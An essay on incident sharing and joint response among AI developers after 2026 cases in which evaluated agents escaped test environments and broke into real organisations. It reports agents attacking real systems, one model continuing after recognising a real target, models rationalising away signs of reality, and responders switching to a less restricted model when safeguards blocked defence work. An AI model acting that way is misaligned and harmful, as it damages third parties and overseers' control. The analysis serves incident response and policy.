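The weight also depends on how likely a company thinks another round is. If it values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's, but sees only a 60 per cent chance that it will still need its partner by then, its weight is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is just too low. A developer that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals might reason this way.

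This calculation assumes that each company notices when the other stays silent, which is unrealistic for incidents that happen on a company's own servers. If a company discovers its partner's silence with probability *d* in each round, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ 3 / (3 + 2*d*).

If the chance of discovery is one in four, δ must be at least 0.86. Under such an arrangement, companies can share faithfully or hide their worst incidents for years.

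A penalty for silence can make companies share even if they aren't patient. If the penalty is more than 3, sharing becomes a company's better choice even in a single round, whatever the other company does. If only a quarter of silent companies get caught, the penalty has to exceed 12. It could be a fine under a mandatory reporting law, expulsion from a sharing group, or bad publicity.

A larger group strengthens the case for sharing. In a group of six companies, one report can help five others, so it is worth 25 in total, while its sender still loses about 3. If the group can expel a member that doesn't share, the threshold falls to 3/25, or 0.12. But having more members also creates more chances of a leak and makes it harder to notice one that never contributes.

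*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents an economic model of companies that choose how much to spend on security and whether to share security information. In the model, sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money. Without some further incentive, though, each company would try to use the others' information while withholding its own.

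In the model in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005), sharing is worth more in industries where customers can easily switch between products, because better security attracts customers and eases the pressure to compete on price. Sharing also encourages companies to invest more in security, whereas in the earlier model each company spent less. If Gal-Or and Ghose are right, fierce competition between AI developers is no reason to expect sharing to fail. However, both papers are theoretical, and they concern companies defending themselves against outsiders. Incidents involving a developer's own agents are more embarrassing to report, so the developer probably has more to lose by sharing than the companies in either model.

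### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover.

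Members agreed that they may report three categories of information. The first is flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards or corrupted training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and who might be behind them. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons, advanced hacking, and the ability to act autonomously.

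Recipients may use a report only for a fixed list of safety or security purposes. For example, they can use it to improve their monitoring, tests or incident response plans, but not to make a more attractive product. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. These measures address most of the disadvantages of sharing in the game, although the Forum has not explained how it would detect a member misusing a report.

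In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found it unclear how the members were carrying out or using the agreement. The following February, a progress report, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The Forum had also used this material to develop guidance and test data for requests about biology or hacking that could serve either good or harmful purposes. The progress report did not state how many reports members had sent, how quickly they had sent them, or whether every member had sent any.

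Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another company's outputs in breach of its terms of service. Hindustan Times carried the story as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

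Most of these uses fit the game well, because sharing the information does the sender little harm. A list of jailbreaks or suspicious accounts mostly reveals what outsiders have done, and stopping distillation protects each member's revenue. A company would harm itself much more by admitting that its own agents escaped from a test. Such an event could count as a flaw or a dangerous capability under the agreement, but the Forum's examples of flaws and threats all involve somebody attacking a model. There is no public record of whether OpenAI used the channel in July 2026, or of any member using it to report an escape by its own agents.

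The agreement also leaves out organisations that would need a warning. Hugging Face, xAI, DeepSeek and Cohere are not members. The Forum planned to test sharing with other developers of advanced models and was still working on this in May 2026. Chinese developers are unlikely to be among the first, since members already use the channel to catch some of them copying models. But a Chinese laboratory's agents could break into an American company just as easily, and a warning about a failure pattern would reveal little that helps a rival build a better model.

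### Sharing centres and plans for an AI version

Other industries have solved some of these problems with information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The US government began encouraging them in 1998, and banks, power companies and hospitals now have their own. A member sends a report to the centre, whose analysts can remove the company's name, compare the report with others and warn the other members. This makes reporting less risky for the sender and lets the centre see which members never contribute.

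A sharing system can have many members but few contributors. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated service through which companies and government agencies exchange indicators. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after an important federal agency stopped contributing. A service that can lose this much when one contributor leaves probably has many members who mostly receive. However, the service is not an ISAC, and one agency's departure does not prove that companies were free-riding.

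Experience with AI has also been discouraging. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, began in the hope that companies and governments would collect and share their own cases. Eight years later, according to an article on its site, this has not happened in the way its founders hoped, even though companies are often in the best position to catalogue incidents.

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for an AI centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. There is no public sign that it has opened. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) recommended how to set one up, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as members alongside data centre operators and security agencies. It proposes that the centre cover attacks specific to machine learning. The Forum's agreement also covers these attacks, but without government participation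 or special legal protection. Two months later, CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) described a report that called for the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. This would give developers access to federal services that other critical industries already have.

The government has opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which AI companies, banks, utilities and government engineers use to check and repair software flaws without duplicating one another's work. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported its launch on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says Gold Eagle publishes confirmed flaws through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University.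 A developer whose agents had exploited an unknown flaw could report it to Gold Eagle, but the clearinghouse does not appear to handle reports about why the agents looked for the flaw.

On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations that includes NVIDIA, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). This industry proposal comes closest to what AI incidents require. According to Infosecurity Magazine, members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organisations, and examine everything from the model to the people supervising it. No single vendor could control the findings. These are good rules, but SAFE was still a draft open to comment, and the hard part will be persuading developers to start reporting incidents that embarrass them.

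Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, expected by the end of 2026 or early 2027 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body could require members to share incidents, but it is not yet known whether this one will.

### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who talk to each other risk breaking antitrust law, which prohibits collusion. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation are legal. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case, even if unfounded, can deter companies from cooperating. He also lists incident sharing, including near misses, among the kinds of cooperation that would help developers avoid repeating one another's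 mistakes.

The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They usually judge an exchange of information by its likely effect on competition, so what competitors share matters more than the fact that they are communicating.

In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint policy statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement advises that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information are unlikely to be an antitrust problem, but that companies should keep them separate from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans.

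| What the companies exchange or agree | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Addresses an intruding agent used; a flaw in a shared tool; its repair | Lawful |
| How a model escaped from a test and which safeguards failed | Probably lawful if limited to what others need for safety |
| The next model's release date, its computing budget or the names of major customers | Risky, because rivals could use it to coordinate their business |
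| A joint promise to delay releases until both have fixed the problem | Risky, because it may be an agreement to restrict output |
| Prices, or which company will serve which customers | Agreeing on either is unlawful; exchanging current or planned prices is very risky |

Sharing a legitimate warning can lead to a discussion that carries legal risk. Suppose two developers discover that their agents behave dangerously in the same way, and an engineer suggests that both companies postpone their next models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that coordinated commitments to slow development can look like agreements to restrict output or innovation, and that existing statutes protect them only partly. The engineers should therefore limit their conversation to the warning. Each company can then decide separately whether to delay, and record its own reasons.

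The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some exchanges more firmly than a policy statement can. Under the Act, companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. It also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act does not excuse price-fixing, and it would not stop a company from suing the developer whose agents had broken into its servers.

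It also fits AI incidents imperfectly. The address an agent used and the flaw it exploited are both cyber threat indicators. An explanation of how training made the agent persistent may not be one, although other developers might learn more from it. *AI Integrity* identifies the same gap for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, and recommends that the Department of Homeland Security establish an explicit safe harbour. Congress would probably need to pass legislation for a safe harbour to bind the courts reliably.

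Congress has let the existing Act lapse twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest stopgap law, which National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* dates to 2 September 2026, keeps the Act in force until 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date on 23 November.

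The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate has not begun debating its version, after a vote to start failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will not support a long renewal without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

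If the Act expires again, its protections will still cover information that developers shared while it was in force, but not information they share afterward. Developers can still rely on the 2014 statement. Industry groups told House leaders in July that another lapse would put Gold Eagle at risk. These groups have an interest in a long renewal, but their concern is plausible because a cautious lawyer may stop a company from contributing as soon as the protection ends.

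### The argument over an exemption

Neither Congress nor the regulators appear to have adopted an antitrust exemption for AI safety. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for OpenAI to have a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which the three companies had already been doing for several weeks. Aidan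 Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver.

Much of this argument is about slowing development, which raises harder legal questions than telling a rival about a failed safeguard. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He is probably right about incident reports, since a developer can describe how its agents escaped without mentioning prices, customers or release dates.

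Official reassurance has limits, however, because a policy statement does not bind the courts and private companies can bring antitrust cases too. Companies also have less guidance to consult, since the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors stopped representing their position in 2024. The practical answer is to use the Justice Department's business-review process, in which companies describe a specific plan and learn whether the department intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has said any leading AI laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. The Forum's members could submit a one-page template for incident reports, which would probably settle most of the doubt faster than a new law.

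### What publicity changed

After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July about the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and OpenAI reviewed its past runs. By early August, models from both companies were known to have attacked real targets during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported potentially harmful activity by both companies' models against real people and organisations. Cases linked to Meta and Google also became public in 2026.

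OpenAI's first announcement contained few technical details. Arnold and Llerena wrote that month that the public knew remarkably little about the breach. Other developers could not have used the announcement to search for a specific address or file. They did learn from it that such an escape was possible, and that customers, journalists and politicians would soon ask them whether their own agents had done the same.

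Public reporting affects competitors differently from private sharing. A private report gives a rival's engineers something precise to look for, but its executives can ignore it without anyone knowing. Even a vague public report is harder to ignore, because executives who have not looked for similar incidents have no good answer when somebody asks. In the game, publicity penalizes silence because a developer that hides an incident risks having a victim or researcher expose it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

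The sequence of events suggests that publicity prompted searches that the private channel had not. The Forum's agreement had existed for 16 months when OpenAI made its announcement, and the large searches came afterwards. But members may have exchanged warnings that remain secret, and some of the searches might have happened anyway. OpenAI also could not have privately reported the break-in before connecting it with its own agents.

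Public disclosure reached people whom a private channel would have missed. Arnold and Llerena credit employees of OpenAI and its competitors, along with academics and online sceptics, with asking many of the questions that helped others understand the breach. But the first company to disclose voluntarily attracts the most scrutiny. A company that discloses a similar incident a week later probably suffers less, because reporters don't treat it as the only one with the problem.

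Companies can warn each other sooner and in more detail through a private channel than in public. OpenAI published its technical report more than a month after the breach, and a public document cannot safely describe a flaw that other companies have not fixed. In the invented incident, the developer should call the dental software firm first, then send competitors its warning about missing files on the first afternoon. It can publish its account once the firm has secured its server.

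The Forum could help show which channel prompts companies to act by publishing, once a year, how many reports members sent about their own models, how many members sent none, and how often a report led a recipient to find a similar incident. These totals would not identify any company or incident, but members would know whether the others were also sharing reports.

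## Responding jointly when several organisations are involved

A developer that warns a competitor can let the competitor decide what to do next. When both are involved in the same incident, they have to act together, but neither can give the other orders. An incident commander at OpenAI can stop OpenAI's tests but can't make Hugging Face hand over a log. Each company also has evidence the other lacks. The developer can read what its agents did and how they reasoned, while the affected party can see what happened on its own servers.

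### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day to inquire as a worried customer. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff. The later technical report, which gives 17 July, is more likely to be right.

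The connection came on 20 July through an account at an outside storage service that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1. OpenAI's responders had traced some of the attack on their own systems to this account, where the agents had stored credentials and tools between 9 and 13 July. Some of the credentials were for Hugging Face, so OpenAI contacted the company again to have them replaced.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and in its own investigation had found both the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Each match alone could have had an innocent explanation. Careless users leave Hugging Face credentials in public places, and OpenAI was a customer, so the name of one of its servers might appear in Hugging Face's records. Together, the matches were very unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and described the two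 companies as partners in the response.

The companies might have made the connection on 17 July. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the server name and the storage account, so Hugging Face may not have had them by then. If it did, OpenAI could have recognised its own server as soon as Hugging Face sent the name. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended four days earlier, so Hugging Face would mainly have gained a quicker explanation. OpenAI had more to gain, because its agents did not read the 956 secrets on its own systems until 19 July, and stopping the tests on 17 or 18 July would probably have prevented that.

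OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, which invited a yes or no. It could also have explained that it was running hacking tests and that agents had escaped such tests before, and asked Hugging Face to search for a short list of addresses. The staff who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the earlier escapes. But a developer can make it routine to send such a list whenever a supplier or customer reports a breach, even if nobody suspects the developer's own agents.

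The companies cooperated more closely once they knew they were investigating the same event. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the 23-page account Hugging Face published on 27 July. That account did not name the software through which the agents had reached the internet. OpenAI identified it the next day as JFrog's Artifactory. Hugging Face also had to clarify that the agents had used an application left unsecured by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and had not compromised Modal itself. Before publishing an account of a shared incident, companies should show the relevant passages to each organisation they name.

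Hugging Face's responders first tried to defend against the attack with models from Anthropic, which had no part in it. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the responders switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Because defending against hacking can look a lot like hacking, developers could agree in advance on how to verify a company under attack and give its responders a model with fewer restrictions.

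### One contractor, four developers

The other large case of 2026 involved Irregular, a small company in Tel Aviv that tests models' hacking ability for several developers. Irregular told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. One scenario also used an invented company name that turned out to belong to a real company, and some models broke into the real company while searching for the invented one. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

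Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic discovered them after an announcement by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In the most serious break-in, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
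| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its hacking tests and identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, and keeps trying to reach the third |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| Late July | Irregular tells the other developers concerned, including Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
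| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that one of its models broke into an outside company |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May |

The warning reached the other clients quickly. OpenAI heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic's call. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers, but Anthropic's account is that Anthropic warned Irregular first. Irregular told CNBC the same, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which also reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular. The public accounts describe Irregular telling clients about their own models, but they do not show whether it also told them what Anthropic's models had done, which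 was public from 30 July.

Anthropic could have told Irregular sooner. It stopped its own tests on Thursday 23 July but didn't tell Irregular until the following Monday. Irregular usually completes a set of tests in 48 to 72 hours, so another client could have started and finished one in between, though nobody has reported that this happened. A developer that distrusts a contractor's test enough to stop using it should call the contractor the same day, even if all it can say is that the test may be connected to the internet.

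One company may have been the victim of several developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the case of the matching name "involved a few of our customers". Each of those developers had a reason to contact the company, which may have received several calls about what looked like several attackers. Irregular knew about all the cases and was best placed to arrange a single call with an engineer from each developer. It has written that it made sure the affected parties were notified, but it has not said who called whom.

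### What Irregular's clients left unsaid

On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its own account to follow "public comments from all relevant customers". By then it had told Google, which said nothing publicly for another five weeks. Readers of Irregular's account in August could reasonably have concluded that no fourth developer was involved.

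Irregular probably owed Google confidentiality. But without naming any client, it could have written that some had not yet commented, or reported how many outside organisations its tests had harmed.

The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google confirmed the break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, but thought a public disclosure unnecessary because the model did no damage and stopped each time it identified the system as real. That is a reasonable argument against an urgent announcement, but a weaker one for saying nothing for seven weeks while three competitors took the blame for the same faulty test. Google's case was also useful evidence because it allowed a comparison between a model that stops and one that carries on.

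Irregular regards the cases as one underlying issue, not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Constantin thinks the common cause makes the cases mainly about managing a supplier, and less about four developers losing control of their models.

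The engineers had one problem to fix, the open connection, but the affected organisations faced several, and the models behaved differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised a real company's systems, while a newer research model stopped. A joint response should therefore keep one record of the shared cause and a separate record for each model and each affected party.

Irregular has still not published a total incident count, and Anthropic's first count was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, in an evaluation built by the same partner. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Having to give evidence to an outsider apparently made Anthropic check its own records.

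METR's investigation of Anthropic is broader than its review at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, it will run for at least eight weeks, cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information. But it covers only one developer, and there is no public sign of a single investigation covering Irregular and all four clients. Such an investigation would be the best way to find out why nobody noticed the open connection for months.

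Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, confirm before each evaluation that the block works, and monitor runs as they happen. These are good rules for preventing another escape, but the published list does not cover warning a tester's other clients. A contract could require the tester to alert, within 24 hours, every client that used the same environment, without naming the client that found the fault. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which would save lawyers from negotiating this during an incident.

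### Sharing command

Emergency services have long dealt with incidents in which nobody has authority over everyone. When a fire crosses from a state forest into a national one, neither forest's managers can command the other's crews. Under the Incident Command System, responders handle this through unified command, in which commanders from each organisation agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and choose one operations chief to direct the work. Each organisation keeps its legal authority and remains responsible for its own staff.

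The company that caused the harm can be part of a unified command. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, BP worked in the command alongside the US Coast Guard because it had the equipment and engineers needed to close its well. BP's involvement was unavoidable, but it had a drawback. For weeks the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put the initial flow at about 62,000. BP eventually pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had told legislators about the flow.

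An AI developer would be in much the same position. Only its staff can stop its agents and interpret their reasoning, so the other organisations need it to take part in the response. It also has an interest in making the damage look small. The affected party should therefore be able to check the developer's claims against its own logs, and the developer should not be able to veto what the affected party publishes.

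Unified command also takes practice. Fire crews share a vocabulary and have usually worked together before. OpenAI and Hugging Face had an ordinary commercial relationship, and a victim of one of Irregular's tests may never have heard of Irregular. Such companies won't set up a full command structure quickly, but they can agree on one daily call, one list of objectives and one person to run the work on each affected system.

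### Repairing a shared flaw

Software companies use a different arrangement, called multi-party vulnerability disclosure, for flaws that affect many of them. The person who finds the flaw privately tells the software's maker, who prepares a fix. Other companies whose products contain the flaw learn about it under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set date. If many companies are involved, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can manage the process.

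OpenAI's dealings with JFrog are a simple example. OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July, reported others later, and helped test the repairs. It publicly named the product on 28 July, and JFrog has confirmed that it fixed the flaw through which the agents got out. JFrog's other customers, possibly including OpenAI's competitors, could then protect themselves without having to negotiate with OpenAI.

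OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already covered flaws the company finds through its own use of other firms' software, so its staff had a procedure to follow. OpenAI has not said whether it told JFrog in its 6 July report that AI agents had found and used the flaw. JFrog would have wanted to know, because a flaw that an attacker has already used needs to be fixed sooner than one a researcher has only noticed in the code.

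Embargoes are more likely to fail when they involve more companies and last longer. In June 2017, Google researchers told chip makers about serious flaws in their processors, later known as Spectre and Meltdown. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to public software, and the flaws became public six days early. Intel had not warned the US government's cyber response team beforehand. Suppose each company has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret in any week. Three companies would have a 94 per cent chance of keeping it for two weeks (0.99⁶), while eight companies would have only a 38 per cent chance of keeping it for 12 weeks (0.99⁹⁶).

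The two arrangements settle the main questions between companies differently.

| Question | Unified command | Multi-party disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The organisations' commanders jointly, with one operations chief | The software's maker, sometimes with a neutral coordinator |
| When do they publish? | As events require, with statements they have agreed on | On a set date, or earlier if the secret leaks or attacks begin |
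| What evidence do they share? | Whatever the joint plan requires | Enough to reproduce and repair the flaw |

An AI incident may need both disclosure and an urgent response. OpenAI and JFrog could handle the Artifactory flaws through disclosure because there was a product to repair. The agents' behaviour had no equivalent repair, and Hugging Face could not wait for an embargo to end before changing its credentials. Companies should use disclosure for the flaw and run the urgent response separately, so that secrecy about the flaw doesn't delay warnings about the incident.

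### Who could bring rivals together

Someone has to contact the other organisations and invite them to respond jointly. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate because its members already exchange confidential reports, but it has no authority over them, and most of the companies harmed in 2026 were not members. An affected party might also doubt that a body funded by developers would press one of them for embarrassing evidence.

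The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has more relevant experience. In 2024 it ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. Microsoft hosted the first, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. Scale AI hosted the second, which simulated an AI-related incident at a financial company. About 150 people took part in total. CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook lists what a company should report, such as the affected systems and how staff detected the problem, and explains how CISA passes the information on. Companies can label each report to show how widely recipients may share it.

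The exercise's main published finding was that participants needed closer cooperation and clearer ways to share information. This is believable but not very informative, because almost any exercise would produce it. CISA has published little about how long participants took or where they failed. The playbook focuses on attacks against AI systems, is voluntary, and gives CISA no power to order a developer to stop a model. The agency also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, which probably weakened its ability to run a complicated response.

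A more useful exercise would measure how long teams from two companies take to connect the clues when each team has half of them. OpenAI and Hugging Face took three days from their first contact to their first match. Repeating the exercise with a contractor and four rival clients would show whether a warning reaches all of them, and whether the affected party gets one coherent call or four separate ones.

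Government AI institutes understand the models better than a general cybersecurity agency does. The UK's AI Security Institute also has recent experience of an incident during its own testing. OpenAI reports that the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within roughly an hour. The Record notes that in its report the institute identified the models, counted the incidents, gave detection times and promised an independent review, while Irregular did none of these in its account. The institute is therefore a credible choice to convene a joint response, except when its own tests cause the harm. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has technical staff and voluntary testing agreements with developers, but neither institute was set up to command an emergency response.

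A new body could combine these strengths, with staff who know the models, a duty officer at all hours, and seats for cloud companies and other likely victims. But it would take years to earn trust, and incidents are already happening. For now, CISA or its equivalent in the affected party's country should convene the response when outsiders are in danger, with an AI institute as technical adviser. The Forum can keep a current list of phone numbers for every developer's duty commander, including those at companies that aren't members, so that responders can reach them in the first hour.

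### Stopping together

If several developers' models share a dangerous fault, each developer may hesitate to stop alone. *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the summer's breaches led Dario Amodei to call for an industrywide slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed. Anthropic distinguishes one company putting safety before speed from a whole industry doing so, and supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the industry.

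In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described such a mechanism, called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor they all hire, or the law. An escape like the one in July could trigger the same steps.

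Critics can object that competitors who agree to stop work may break antitrust law, that nobody can verify a pause, and that a company which secretly continues will gain a lead. Proving that a rival isn't training a model anywhere would require access to data centres that several companies own. If each of six developers has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all six keep it is only 53 per cent (0.9⁶). A developer that makes this calculation and expects somebody to cheat has less reason to stop.

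These objections are much weaker against a narrow pause, such as an agreement to stop using one faulty test. A company that cheats gains perhaps a few days of test results and risks another break-in. If five of six developers stop, most of the danger is gone. It is also far easier for an outside reviewer to check the logs of one test than to check every data centre.

In July, after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, which was close to a narrow pause. This one supplier's decision protected every client without requiring the clients to trust each other or discuss their release dates. A cloud company or software maker could likewise disable a service that several developers' agents had learned to abuse.

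A narrow pause can't fix a fault in the models themselves, however. Anthropic thinks its incidents were partly alignment failures, in which models explained away signs that their targets were real and took harmful actions to complete a task. Closing an internet connection leaves those tendencies in place. Developers that find the same tendency in several models may also need to stop some training, which will raise the harder objections. A law or a government order would probably be the safest basis for that, because it would bind every developer without depending on a private agreement between competitors.

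### Two rivals and one cloud provider

Suppose two rival developers, Alder and Birch, rent computers from the same cloud provider. At 10:00, the provider's engineers notice that customers' storage volumes are disappearing, including those behind a hospital's booking system. By 10:40 they have traced some of the deletions to an Alder account and others to a Birch account, but neither developer has noticed anything.

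The provider's incident commander suspends both accounts at 10:45, as the contracts allow, and then rings each developer's duty manager. By 11:30 the three companies' commanders are on a call. They agree to make sure the deletions have stopped, then restore the hospital's data, then look for the cause. They divide the remaining work as follows.

| Task | Who leads | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The provider's commander chairs, and one of her engineers directs all work on the provider's systems | Alder and Birch each command their own staff and models |
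| Stopping agents | Each developer, for its own agents everywhere | The provider may suspend any account without waiting |
| Evidence | The provider keeps the shared incident record | An outside reviewer reads each developer's transcripts, which the rival does not see |
| Notification | The provider tells its customers, and all three call the national cybersecurity agency together | Each company makes its own legally required reports |
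| Public statements | All three publish an agreed paragraph at 17:00 | Any of them may publish sooner if customers need to act, after warning the others |

Whoever owns a system has the final say over it. Alder cannot decide when Birch may restart its research, so the two competitors also avoid a discussion that would raise antitrust concerns. Each company needs the provider's consent before running agents on the provider's computers again.

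The provider has lost 900 volumes. Alder's logs show commands to delete 660 of them, and Birch's show commands to delete 260. If each developer investigated alone, Alder would probably blame Birch for the other 240, and Birch would blame Alder for the other 640. When the provider compares the two lists, it finds 60 volumes on both. The two developers' agents therefore account for 660 + 260 − 60 = 860 volumes, and nobody can explain the other 40. If the provider had only added the two totals, it would have got 920, which would seem to account for every lost volume.

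The commander keeps the search going. At 15:20 an engineer finds that a second Birch account, which nobody had suspended, deleted the 40 volumes. The account has deleted nothing since 10:30, but an agent could still have used it. The engineer suspends it, and Birch's staff start checking its logs for anything the agent read.

At 16:30 the companies agree on the shared paragraph:

*This morning, AI agents operated by Alder and Birch deleted 900 storage volumes belonging to the provider's customers. The provider has restored 850 of them, including the hospital's. We do not yet know why the agents did this. Customers can call the provider's emergency line for help.*

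Alder's lawyers want to add that the last open account belonged to Birch. The commander leaves this out of the shared paragraph, which is meant to help customers rather than assign blame. But she requires it in the provider's notice to the owners of the 40 volumes, because they need to know that an agent could have reached their data until 15:20. Birch asks her to wait until it finishes reading the logs. She sends the notice at 17:00 and promises the customers an update when Birch is done.
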